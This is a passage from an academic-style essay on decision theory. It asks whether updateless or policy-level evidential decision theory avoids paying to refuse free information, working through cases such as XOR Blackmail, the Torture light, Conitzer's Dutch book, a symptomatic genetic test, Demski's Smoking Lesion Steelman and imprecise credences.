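An agent can evaluate whole policies without being updateless. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents that alternate between acting and observing, and find two ways to extend EDT to this setting. In both, the agent estimates what it will see next by conditioning on its past. Under the action-evidential rule, it also conditions on its next act. Under the policy-evidential rule, it conditions on its entire future policy, so it weights each observation by P(e | π), as in the formula for V(π). Everitt et al. prove that the distinction makes no difference for CDT, because a causal agent does not treat its future acts as evidence about what it will see next.

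They apply both rules to a version of Optional Newcomb without the fee. The prior probability that the box is full is one half, and the predictor is 99% accurate.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look, one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Look, one box whatever it sees | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, both boxes whatever it sees | $501,000 | $11,000 |
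| Look, one box if full, both if empty | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, both if full, one box if empty | $500,500 | $500,500 |

An action-evidential agent learns nothing about the box from the fact that it looks, so before looking, it assigns a probability of one half to the box being full under every policy that involves looking. This makes looking and then taking one box seem much worse than taking one box without looking. Under the policy-evidential rule, the two policies have equal value, which agrees with the proof.

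In Everitt and colleagues' version, the two policies that respond to the contents are worth $500,500 under both rules, far below the $990,010 calculated above for "one box if full, both if empty". Everitt and colleagues specify how likely each act is given what the box contains, but not what the agent would have done had it seen something else. A policy that responds to the contents fits their predictor's accuracy equally well whether the box is full or empty, so conditioning on that policy leaves the probability that the box is full at its prior value of one half. Their version is another way to fill in details the problem leaves open, and the constant policies again keep their policy-evidential values.

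Even so, the policy-evidential agent refuses to look. Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be time consistent, meaning that each act it prescribes must be the one the agent rates best when the time comes to act. The policy of looking and then taking one box whatever it sees fails this test, because the agent prefers both boxes once it has looked. The only time-consistent policy that involves looking is to take both boxes whatever it sees, so the policy-evidential agent would pay the same $979,000 as before to avoid looking. The action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent earns the most money in this problem by being indifferent about looking and then taking one box. An agent that ranks policies with the policy-evidential rule can make those choices, but only if it drops the requirement of time consistency and follows the best policy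 after it has looked.

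## Which failures of evidential agents disappear when they stop updating?

In Optional Newcomb, an evidential agent that carries out its best policy is willing to look in the box, while one that updates pays to avoid looking. If updating causes this failure, giving it up should also help in other cases where evidential agents pay for good news. It does help with a blackmail letter and a rigged warning light, and it also stops evidential agents from accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But causal agents can avoid all three losses while still updating, which makes it harder to blame updating alone.

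### XOR Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised the blackmail case for an artificial agent that trades shares. The agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal and may then send a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends it in only two cases, when there is no scandal and the agent will pay, and when there is a scandal and the agent will not pay.

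In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe a version of the case that they call XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that she received it because either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she will not.

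Suppose the homeowner is an evidential agent that updates, and the letter arrives. If she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

Levinstein and Soares do not say how likely the termites are. The table assumes a 1% chance and a predictor who is never wrong.

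| Policy on receiving the letter | Chance of the letter | Loss if it arrives | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 1% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

The updating agent compares only the losses in the third column, where paying looks $999,000 cheaper. It overlooks that a homeowner who would pay has termites whenever no letter arrives. Termites are equally common under both policies, and the only difference is that the paying homeowner also loses $1,000 in the other 99% of cases. An updateless evidential agent compares the totals and refuses to pay.

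An updating agent that foresees its own response would again avoid evidence, paying up to $990 beforehand for a mail filter that blocks such letters. An updateless agent wouldn't pay for the filter, because it expects to lose $10,000 with or without it. The gap between the two policies is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original version, where the paying policy loses $100.2 million on average and the refusing policy loses $0.6 million.

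The updating agent pays even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about how the homeowner would respond, a refuser who gets the letter has a 50% chance of termites, while a payer who gets it has about a 0.01% chance. Even 52% accuracy would be enough, because a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of termites outweighs $1,000.

Before any letter arrives, the homeowner's policy is no evidence about whether she has termites. The two become correlated only when she conditions on the letter, because the predictor considered both in choosing whom to write to. Selection often creates correlations like this. If a club admits only people who are rich or famous, you can infer that a member who isn't rich is famous, even if wealth and fame are unrelated in the general population. The policy-level calculation includes the people who get no letter,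 so this correlation doesn't affect it.

### Torture

Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail counts against EDT, but they prefer a case without a predictor. John's captors secretly toss a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell where a light flashes. After heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1, and after tails these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory. John is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

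If John refuses to pay, the light is a genuine signal and his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he pays, the two flashes must be either red and red or green and red. In the first case, only the first flash is evidence, so the chance of torture is 0.9. In the second, the flashes cancel out and the chance is 0.5. Since he can't tell which case holds, his credence is between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying is therefore better news than refusing, so an updating evidential agent that cares enough about avoiding torture will pay.

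The following average results from 2,000 runs of the experiment, 1,000 with heads and 1,000 with tails, show where the good news comes from.

| Policy on seeing red | Red flashes before torture | Red flashes before release | Share before torture | Runs with torture | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,800 | 200 | 90% | 1,000 | $0 |
| Pay | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% | 1,000 | $2,180 |

Paying adds 90 red flashes to each group of runs, so a smaller share of the red flashes comes before torture, but the same number of runs end in torture. John pays an average of $1.09 a run, because he pays twice if the first light is red (probability 0.5) and once if a red light follows a green one (probability 0.09). From the prior standpoint, the coin is 50/50 whether or not he pays, so an updateless evidential agent refuses to pay. An updating agent would pay up to $1.09 beforehand to be left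 out of the light show.

Isaacs and Levinstein consider this purely news management, because no later decision depends on whether John rigs the light, whereas in Optional Newcomb a later decision does depend on the fee. They compare him to someone with migraines who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack, and pays extra for random false warnings so that each warning will be less alarming. Evidential decision theorists often defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem by pointing out that one-boxers end up rich. Isaacs and Levinstein turn this argument against them, since people who pay in Torture end up with less money than people who refuse and suffer just as often.

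The Torture case is good evidence against EDT in its classic, updating form, which Isaacs and Levinstein say is their target. It doesn't quite show, as they also want it to, that weighting upstream facts by their probability given the act is irrational. An updateless evidential agent uses the same kind of conditional probability, with a policy in place of the act, and the probability of tails given either policy is one half.

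### What should John believe when he sees red?

John's uncertainty about which round he is in resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she won't remember the first awakening. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she was sure to wake up either way. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because a third of the awakenings in a long series of trials follow heads.

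The original verdict on Torture depends on a related dispute about whether evidence of where or when you are should change your credences about what the world is like. Some philosophers accept what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which says it should not. On that view, John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that, whether or not he has a policy of paying, the probability of at least one red light is 0.59 and the probability of tails together with at least one red light is 0.495. Rigging affects the device only after John has seen red, so it can't change whether he sees red at least once. His credence in torture is therefore 0.495/0.59, about 84%, whatever he does, and even an updating evidential agent keeps its dollar.

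Isaacs and Levinstein reply that most philosophers reject the thesis, partly because it has odd results. Suppose the captors replace the green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and the red flash with green, red, red. John is now certain to see each colour at least once, so the thesis implies that the flashes tell him nothing about the coin.

Isaacs and Levinstein also change the case so that the thesis no longer matters. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round, so John never has the same experience twice. When he sees a dim red light, his credence in torture is about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't, and the major views of self-locating belief all give these figures. Paying usually means paying twice, so an updating evidential agent will pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $58 to it. They suggest another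 version for anyone who thinks memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, in which John has a twin and both are sure to choose alike.

The calculation from the prior doesn't require a view on any of this, because it never asks which round John is in.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A more general argument against combining EDT with updating is that the agent can count the same evidence twice, once when it forms its credence and again when it works out how many similar choices its own choice is evidence about.

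Suppose 100 identical agents share a bank account. Each gives 50% credence to a mathematical claim and then checks it on a calculator. Ninety-nine calculators give the right answer and one gives the wrong one. Every agent whose calculator shows "true" may take a bet that adds $1 to the account if the claim is true and removes $1,000 if it is false.

An agent that sees "true" becomes 99% confident in the claim. If it considered only its own bet, it would expect to lose $9.01 and would decline:

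0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

But an evidential agent takes its choice as a sign of what the others with the same reading will do. If the claim is true, 99 agents have that reading and together they win $99. If it is false, only one agent has it and the account loses $1,000. The agent now expects the account to gain:

0.99 × $99 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $88.01.

So it accepts. From the prior standpoint this is a terrible policy:

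0.5 × $99 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$450.50.

When an agent sees evidence e and updates, its credence in a hypothesis H becomes proportional to P(H) · P(e | H). The number of agents who see e is also proportional to P(e | H), so an updating agent that counts all their similar choices weights each agent's payoff by P(H) · P(e | H)². The policy-level calculation uses P(e | H) only once. An agent that counts only its own bet gets that single factor from updating, which is why updating works so well in ordinary life. An evidential agent that counts all the similar choices has already included the factor, so it should use its prior instead of updating.

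An updating agent might try to avoid the mistake by treating its choice as evidence about what more people will choose. Suppose the agents whose calculators report "false" can take the mirror-image bet, and all 100 agents are sure to make the same decision about trusting their calculators. If they all trust them, 99 agents win $1 and one loses $1,000 whether or not the claim is true, so the updating agent declines. The Relevance Limiting Thesis would also help. Since someone's calculator reports "true" either way, the thesis implies that the agent's credence stays at 50%.

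### Conitzer's Dutch book

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs a set of bets against which neither remedy works. A Dutch book is a series of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. An earlier Dutch book, from Christopher Hitchcock, targets halfers. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A halfer considers each bet fair, but she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands, because on tails she buys the losing bet twice.

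This works only if she follows CDT. A halfer who follows EDT takes buying the second bet as a sign that she buys it every time she wakes, so she compares a gain of 10 on heads with a loss of 20 on tails, and declines. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfer position, answers Hitchcock by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem. Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that halfers who follow EDT are immune to Dutch books in general, as are thirders who follow CDT. The evidential halfer counts the tails bet twice, and the causal thirder gives double weight to tails, so they accept the same bets.

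Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has exactly the same information every time she wakes. In his variant she wakes on both days, still without any memory of the day before. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If Beauty wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain:

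- it is Monday, and tomorrow's room will be grey;
- it is Monday, and tomorrow's room will be black;
- it is Tuesday, and yesterday's room was black.

Each of these contains one awakening in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that the second coin landed "opposite" with probability 2/3.

Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". In every white or black room, he offers another that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

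| | Second coin "grey" | Second coin "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Second bet | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the first bet, which gains 1 on average. In a white room, a causal agent values the second bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and declines. An evidential agent reasons that the colours give her no reason to choose differently, so if she accepts in a white room she also accepts in a black one. She therefore values the bet at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = +4 and accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept in a black room, so she is sure to lose 2 across the two bets.

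Conitzer traces the error to a biased selection of cases. In a white room, the evidential agent counts what she would win in a black room, but seeing white has ruled out the case where her only bet is in a black room and loses. If she evaluates her policy from the prior standpoint, that case is included, and always accepting the second bet has expected value ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. Accepting it only in white rooms, or only in black ones, is worth −1.5, and never accepting it is worth 0. An updateless evidential agent therefore takes the first bet, declines the second, and gains 1 on average.

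An updating evidential agent could avoid the trap by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. We can also add to the story that doctors have examined Beauty's brain and found that the colour of the room doesn't influence her decisions. The case also shows why the first remedy for the calculator case doesn't work in general. There the agent did better by treating its choice as evidence about agents with different information, but here Beauty loses money by doing so.

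The bookmaker needs no inside knowledge. He could sleep and forget along with Beauty, and she would accept the bets even if he explained his plan on Sunday. Memory loss isn't essential either, since the same bets work against two psychological twins with a joint account, one of whom wakes for the white rooms and the other for the black. Conitzer is more cautious about this version, because it is less clear that a group of agents is irrational if it collectively accepts a sure loss. He also notes that his argument doesn't seem to cover cases where an act is evidence about something in the environment, such as a brain lesion or a predictor's decision. He still calls the result a serious blow to EDT, but he doesn't consider whether updating is at fault.

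### Causal agents update too

There is a strong argument for Conitzer's view. A causal agent that receives the blackmail letter updates on it, becomes almost certain that it has termites, and keeps its $1,000 because paying wouldn't help. It also updates on the red light and leaves the device alone. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that in Sleeping Beauty problems, a causal agent with thirder credences is safe from certain Dutch books, provided that it knows beforehand which bets it will be offered, always faces the same bet when it has the same information, and cannot affect its later awakenings or other bets by betting. Since an agent can update and still avoid these losses, updating alone can't be the cause, and the fault may lie in combining it with EDT.

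Evidential decision theorists have also looked for repairs that leave updating in place. Ellery Eells argued that an agent can notice the pull of its own beliefs and desires (the "tickle") before it acts, and that the act then gives no further evidence about a prediction based on them. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that this doesn't help John, because what he learns about the light depends on what he actually chooses. Another proposal allows only ratifiable acts, which are those that still look best supposing the agent has decided on them. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this would plausibly stop John from paying, but object that in some problems it rules out every available act.

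Switching to CDT has its own drawbacks, as Parfit's hitchhiker shows. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a version in which an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to the city only if it promises to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, neither causal nor evidential agents that update see anything to gain by paying. They know this in advance, so they can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them. The table compares the theories from the prior standpoint, assuming the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises.

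| | CDT with updating | EDT with updating | EDT without updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR Blackmail, expected loss | $10,000 | $10,990 | $10,000 |
| Torture, average payment | $0 | $1.09 | $0 |
| Conitzer's bets, average result | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, expected loss | $990,000 | $990,000 | $10,990 |

The first three rows give no reason to prefer one repair to the other, since an evidential agent could avoid the losses either by becoming a causal agent or by giving up updating. The last row favours giving up updating, but only for someone who already agrees that we should judge agents from the prior standpoint. A causal decision theorist can reply that, among people who have reached the city, those who refuse to pay are $1,000 better off.

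A defender of EDT can still point out that in XOR Blackmail and Torture, termites and tails have the same prior probability under every policy. The expected loss from them is therefore also the same, and the policies differ only in what the agent pays. Paying becomes evidence of a better outcome only once the evidential agent conditions on the letter or the light. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence of the million even before the agent observes anything, so an updateless evidential agent still takes one box. Likewise, giving up updating would not save the homeowner her $1,000 if being the kind of person who pays were evidence, before any letter came, that her house was sound.

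## When would a policy-choosing agent still avoid free information?

The policy-level proof assumes that looking is neutral. For an evidential agent, this assumption can fail even if looking has no bad effects, because deciding to look can itself be bad news. Choosing a whole policy in advance doesn't help if choosing a policy that includes looking is also bad news. Other people can also give an agent a reason not to look by rewarding those who don't, though it is then less clear that the information was free.

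### A test that is also a symptom

Suppose a gene causes a disease and also makes people more inclined to take a free test for it. The test is always right and has no side effects. The disease costs 100 units of utility. Treatment costs 10 units and halves the harm, so a sick person who gets treated loses 60. The probability of having the disease is 0.2 given that the agent takes the test and 0.1 given that it doesn't. (All the numbers are invented.)

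With the test, the best policy is to get treatment only after a positive result, which has an expected cost of 0.2 × 60 = 12. Without the test, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and getting treatment just in case has an expected cost of 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 15. An evidential agent that compares policies therefore values testing at −12 and not testing at −10, so it would pay up to 2 units to avoid a free, perfectly accurate test.

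A causal agent uses the same probability of disease to evaluate both testing and not testing. If it thinks it is equally likely to test or not, that probability is 0.15, so testing is worth −0.15 × 60 = −9 and not testing is worth −0.15 × 100 = −15. The probability will shift as the agent decides, but testing is better by at least 4 units for any value between 0.1 and 0.2.

To see where the two sets of figures come from, imagine 1,000 people, half of whom take the test. Assume for simplicity that everyone with the gene gets the disease and nobody else does.

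| | People | Sick | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who test | 500 | 100 | 6,000 | 12 |
| Those who don't | 500 | 50 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Everyone, if all of them tested | 1,000 | 150 | 9,000 | 9 |
| Everyone, if none of them tested | 1,000 | 150 | 15,000 | 15 |

The evidential figures compare two groups with different numbers of carriers, while the causal figures compare what would happen to the same people if they all tested or if none did. Testing saves each carrier 40 units and makes no difference to anyone else. A defender of EDT can still point out that people who don't test lose less on average, just as people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average.

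The first step of the policy-level proof fails here. The constant policy of never getting treatment is worth −10 if the agent doesn't test but −20 if it does, because deciding to test is bad news. Using the result recovers only 8 of those 10 units, so the agent avoids the test.

Updating doesn't cause this avoidance, because the agent makes the whole comparison before it sees any result, and an updating agent would get treatment in exactly the same cases. In XOR Blackmail, the homeowner's policy was not evidence about termites until the letter came, but here the gene links the agent's policy to the disease from the start. So at least some evidence avoidance comes from evidentialism itself. The link must be fairly strong, though. If the probability of disease without testing is 0.1, the agent refuses the test only if testing raises it above 1/6.

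The agent avoids the genetic test because carriers are more likely to decide to take it, which makes that decision evidence of being a carrier. This is different from simply hiding from a bad result. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay in defence of evidential reasoning, describes a patient who is waiting for a lung biopsy result and gives a false postal address so that no bad news can arrive. The patient knows that no letter would come in any case, so the lack of one is not evidence about cancer. If sick and healthy patients are equally likely to try the trick, EDT gives them no reason to.

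### The tickle defence

If Ellery Eells's tickle defence works, a self-aware agent can't be in this position. Suppose the gene influences people's decisions only by giving them an urge to test, which they can feel. Half of them have the urge. The probability of disease is 0.2 for those who do and 0.1 for those who don't, whatever they decide, so the urge "screens off" the decision from the disease. For an agent with the urge, testing is worth −12 and not testing is worth −20. Without the urge, the values are −6 and −10, so the agent takes the test either way.

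An updateless agent evaluates its options from before it noticed any urge, so it might seem unable to use this defence. But it can choose a policy that assigns an act to each feeling:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Test in either case | −9 |
| Test only with the urge | −11 |
| Test only without the urge | −13 |
| Never test | −15 |

These values assume that adopting one of the policies provides no evidence about the gene. Policy-level EDT then recommends testing in either case, and its values for always testing and never testing match the causal agent's.

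*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the main ideas behind this kind of defence. A rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and the agent knows this. It is also sufficiently aware of all three, perhaps because it can watch itself deliberate.

The defence fails if the agent can't detect the urge. It also fails if the gene can change the decision directly, so that two people with the same feelings and reasons decide differently. For an agent that chooses policies, it fails when the gene affects which policy the agent adopts, because the choice of policy is then still a symptom, however many feelings the policy takes into account. The defence doesn't need to work perfectly, though. If self-awareness reduced the probability of disease given testing from 0.2 to 0.16, and left the probability given not testing at 0.1, testing would be worth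 −9.6 and the agent would take the test.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* dismisses the defence that someone is testing because of an argument they have thought through, and not because of a gene. The essay replies that if the correlation holds for agents like them, it also holds for agents who have thought the argument through. If their reasoning breaks the correlation, the statistics never applied to them, and they face a different problem. That seems right for the stipulated case, but the reply depends heavily on who was in the study that found the correlation. If the subjects had never heard of the gene, their behaviour may be a poor guide to the health of someone deliberating about it.

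### The Smoking Lesion Steelman

The correlation also seems unlikely to persist among people who all follow EDT. If they all knew about the gene, they would all refuse the test. Carriers would then be no more likely to test than anyone else, and refusing would no longer be good news. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski makes this objection to the "smoking lesion", a popular argument for CDT in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), he gives a stronger version that avoids the objection. He thinks CDT gets this version right but updateless EDT does not.

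The agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs but has no information about what the robot wants. The other contains the robot's utility function and combines it with the first part's probabilities to calculate the value of each act. The robot can't observe its own calculations, so it can find out what it wants only from what it does, which rules out the tickle defence.

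Half of the robots are "smoke-lovers", for whom smoking is worth 10. For the other half it is worth −1, because of the expense. Destruction is worth −100 to all of them. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The hunter leaves the other robots alone. The robots know all this but can't see the list.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
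|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Demski assumes every robot occasionally acts at random, so that there is always some smoking to learn from. If the robots follow EDT, their behaviour settles as follows.

1. The other robots have no reason to smoke, so they smoke only by accident.
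2. If smoke-lovers also smoked only by accident, smoking would be no evidence of anything. The chance of destruction would be 50% either way, so a smoke-lover would value smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50. It would start to smoke.
3. If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be a nearly certain sign of destruction, worth −90, and abstaining would be a nearly certain sign of safety, worth about 0. They would stop.
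4. The balance lies in between, where smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the other robots do by accident. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, the same as abstaining.

Smoke-lovers therefore almost never smoke, and the hunter destroys them anyway. How often they smoke depends on the mix of robots. According to a calculation in the comments on Demski's post, they would smoke about 53% of the time if they made up 95% of the population. A causal smoke-lover smokes because it holds the chance of destruction at 50% for both acts and smoking is worth 10 more.

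According to Demski, updateless reasoning doesn't change this, because the robots have no earlier, less informed standpoint that would help them. A robot already has its utility function when it first chooses a policy, so adopting a policy of smoking is as bad a sign as smoking.

The same reasoning applies to free information. If we replace smoking with reading a free report, and the report is worth 10 to the robots on the hunter's list, those robots would almost always refuse to read it.

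Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent, but he doesn't think it's an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time, or an especially bad model of how little people know about their own values. One commenter argues that the design is the whole problem, because a smoke-lover uses a smoke-lover's utilities even for the case where it is the other kind of robot. If it used each type's own utilities instead, smoking would be worth ½ × (−90) + ½ × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining ½ × (−100) + ½ × 0 = −50. Both types would get these figures and smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type.

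The same commenter uses the design to argue against CDT. In this version, the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure but later makes it very ill, so smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter destroys before the illness and −90 to one that survives. The other robots never want to smoke. A causal smoke-lover thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving, values smoking at −40, and abstains, although the hunter is certain to destroy it. An evidential smoke-lover takes smoking as proof that it is a smoke-lover, and smokes. Another commenter replies that the causal robot is right to be cautious, and compares it to someone who doesn't know whether they are good or evil and for whom picking up a magic sword that torments evil people is therefore a bad bet.

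Another reader tried to find a case that didn't need a badly designed agent, but conceded that the example rested on a confusion. In it, an agent can check whether a risky mission will succeed before attempting it. The reader suggested that an evidential agent might skip the check, because agents who attempt the mission have usually checked and had good news. But an agent that hasn't checked knows that it hasn't, so under EDT it should check.

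The replies show that Demski's robots are poor evidence for CDT, since a more consistent robot could follow EDT and still smoke. But they don't answer the problem of the genetic test, where the agent knows what it wants and uses the right utilities. If it goes wrong there, it does so because something it can't observe affects its decision. People are often in that position. Demski tentatively suggests that EDT and CDT would agree for an ideal agent that could condition on everything that goes into its decision. For less ideal agents, CDT would then have the advantage of ignoring correlations that fuller self-knowledge would remove. If he is right, the better an evidential agent that chooses policies knows itself, the less often it will avoid symptomatic tests.

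### Looking that others punish

In the bet on Eclipse, checking who the jockey is raises the expected gain from $1 to $2. Suppose there is also a predictor that is right 99% of the time about whether the agent will check. It has already paid the agent $5 if it expected the agent not to check, and nothing otherwise.

- Bet without checking: $1 + 0.99 × $5 = $5.95
- Check, and bet only if the champion rides: $2 + 0.01 × $5 = $2.05

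An evidential agent that chooses policies will refuse to check, and would pay up to $3.90 to avoid finding out. Any reward above about $1.02 would be enough to make it refuse. A causal agent checks, because the $5 reward is either in the account or not, and checking is worth $1 more in both cases. Both agents refuse if the bookmaker watches his customers and pays $5 afterwards to those who didn't check, because betting blind is then worth $6 and checking $2.

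A causal agent can also refuse free information because of how it will later interpret its own decision to look. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent can look out of the window to see whether it is raining before it chooses a black or a white box. A predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she expected it not to. The agent thinks these equally likely, so it values the white box at $1 and the black box at $0.50. If it looks, it will become confident that she expected this and take the black box, so by its initial estimate looking costs it $0.50. Choosing a policy in advance solves this problem, because the causal agent can plan to look and still take the white box, which is worth the same $1. An evidential agent still does better by not looking. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the white box is worth $1.98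 without looking, while the best policy that includes looking is to take the black box, worth $0.99.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, holds that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, except when some perverse agent punishes it for having learned something. He adds that the punisher must lose by doing this, since otherwise the behaviour wouldn't be perverse. But an agent can have a reason to avoid information even if the punisher gains. If an insurer raised its premiums for everyone who had taken a genetic test, it might well make a profit, and its customers would still have a reason not to take one. The punisher's losses matter more to how often such cases will arise.

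One could also say that the exception is unnecessary because the information was never free. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow use "free" to exclude anything the agent regards as a cost, and they also require that looking not affect any event that the success of the available acts depends on. Looking clearly isn't free when the bookmaker watches his customers. A plot summary that would spoil a crime novel isn't free either, even if it costs no money. But checking the jockey doesn't affect a payment that the predictor has already made, and taking the genetic test doesn't affect anyone's genes. If the cost of looking depends on what looking causes, both observations are free, and an agent following policy-level EDT refuses them.

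An evidentialist could define "free" more narrowly, so that an observation is not free if deciding to make it is bad news. Policy-level EDT would then never refuse free information, but the evidentialist would be assuming that bad news is a reason against a decision even when the decision doesn't cause what the news is about, which causal decision theorists dispute.

Ahmed and Salow argue that a rational agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can freely do so, even if it never learns the answer. For example, the agent could program a computer to bet on Eclipse only if the champion rides. If the predictor considers only whether the agent itself checks, this plan is worth $2 + 0.99 × $5 = $6.95, which is $1 more than betting blind. In the medical case, the equivalent would be a clinic that tests people and treats those who need it without telling them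 the result. The evidential agent would still decline if the gene also made people more likely to sign up.

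## Do other theories that refuse information have the same fault?

Agents that aren't evidential may also pay to stay ignorant if they lack exact probabilities, dislike risk more than expected utility theory allows, have blurred observations, or doubt their own future reasoning. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), knew of only one theory that never permits paying to avoid free data: Bayesian decision theory with a single prior whose probabilities add up to 1 and stay additive over infinitely many possibilities.

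In the examples below, the agents' acts are not evidence about the states. If choosing policies helps these agents too, they have something in common with the agent in Optional Newcomb, which avoids looking because looking would lead it to abandon its best plan.

### Credences without exact values

An agent has imprecise credences if its beliefs fit a set of probability functions rather than just one. Someone who knows nothing about an event X might have a set that includes every probability for X from 0 to 1. The set is like a committee whose members each have exact credences and conditionalize on new evidence.

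Suppose a bookmaker offers such an agent a bet on a fair coin, which wins $0.60 on heads and loses $0.40 on tails. Every member gives heads a probability of 0.5, so they all value the bet at $0.10. Before deciding, the agent can find out for free whether the coin "matches" X, meaning that it landed heads and X is true, or tails and X is false. X has nothing to do with the coin. For a member who gives X probability p,

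P(heads | match) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p,

and P(heads | no match) = 1 − p. Whichever report the agent hears, its credence in heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this dilation.

The agent's next choice depends on its decision rule. A worst-case chooser ranks each option by its lowest expected value in the set. After either report, the bet's lowest expected value is −$0.40, so the agent declines it and gets nothing. It can foresee this, so it would pay up to $0.10 not to hear the report. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, work through a similar case with marbles in two urns, and credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld with an earlier one.

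The result changes if the agent applies the worst-case rule to policies.

| Policy after the report | Value for a member who gives X probability p | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the report | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Bet only if they match | 0.5p − 0.2 | −$0.20 |
| Bet only if they don't match | 0.3 − 0.5p | −$0.20 |
| Never bet | $0 | $0 |

The best policy is to bet regardless of the report, which is worth the same as betting without it, so the agent has no reason to avoid the report. The updating agent loses the $0.10 because it uses a different worst case after each report. Its worst case is that X is certainly false if the coin matches, and certainly true if it doesn't. No single probability for X makes the bet bad after both reports.

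As in Optional Newcomb, the agent would like to look and stick to a constant policy, but will abandon that policy whatever it sees. The cause is different, because in Optional Newcomb the policy affects how likely the agent is to see the money, while here each report has a probability of 0.5 under every policy and for every member.

Bradley and Steele use the committee to explain why Good's theorem doesn't prevent the loss. The theorem applies to each member separately, so each would want the report if she alone decided on the bet. A member certain of X would bet only after a match, and expects that policy to earn $0.30. But she knows the committee will decline after either report, so she votes against hearing it, as does every other member.

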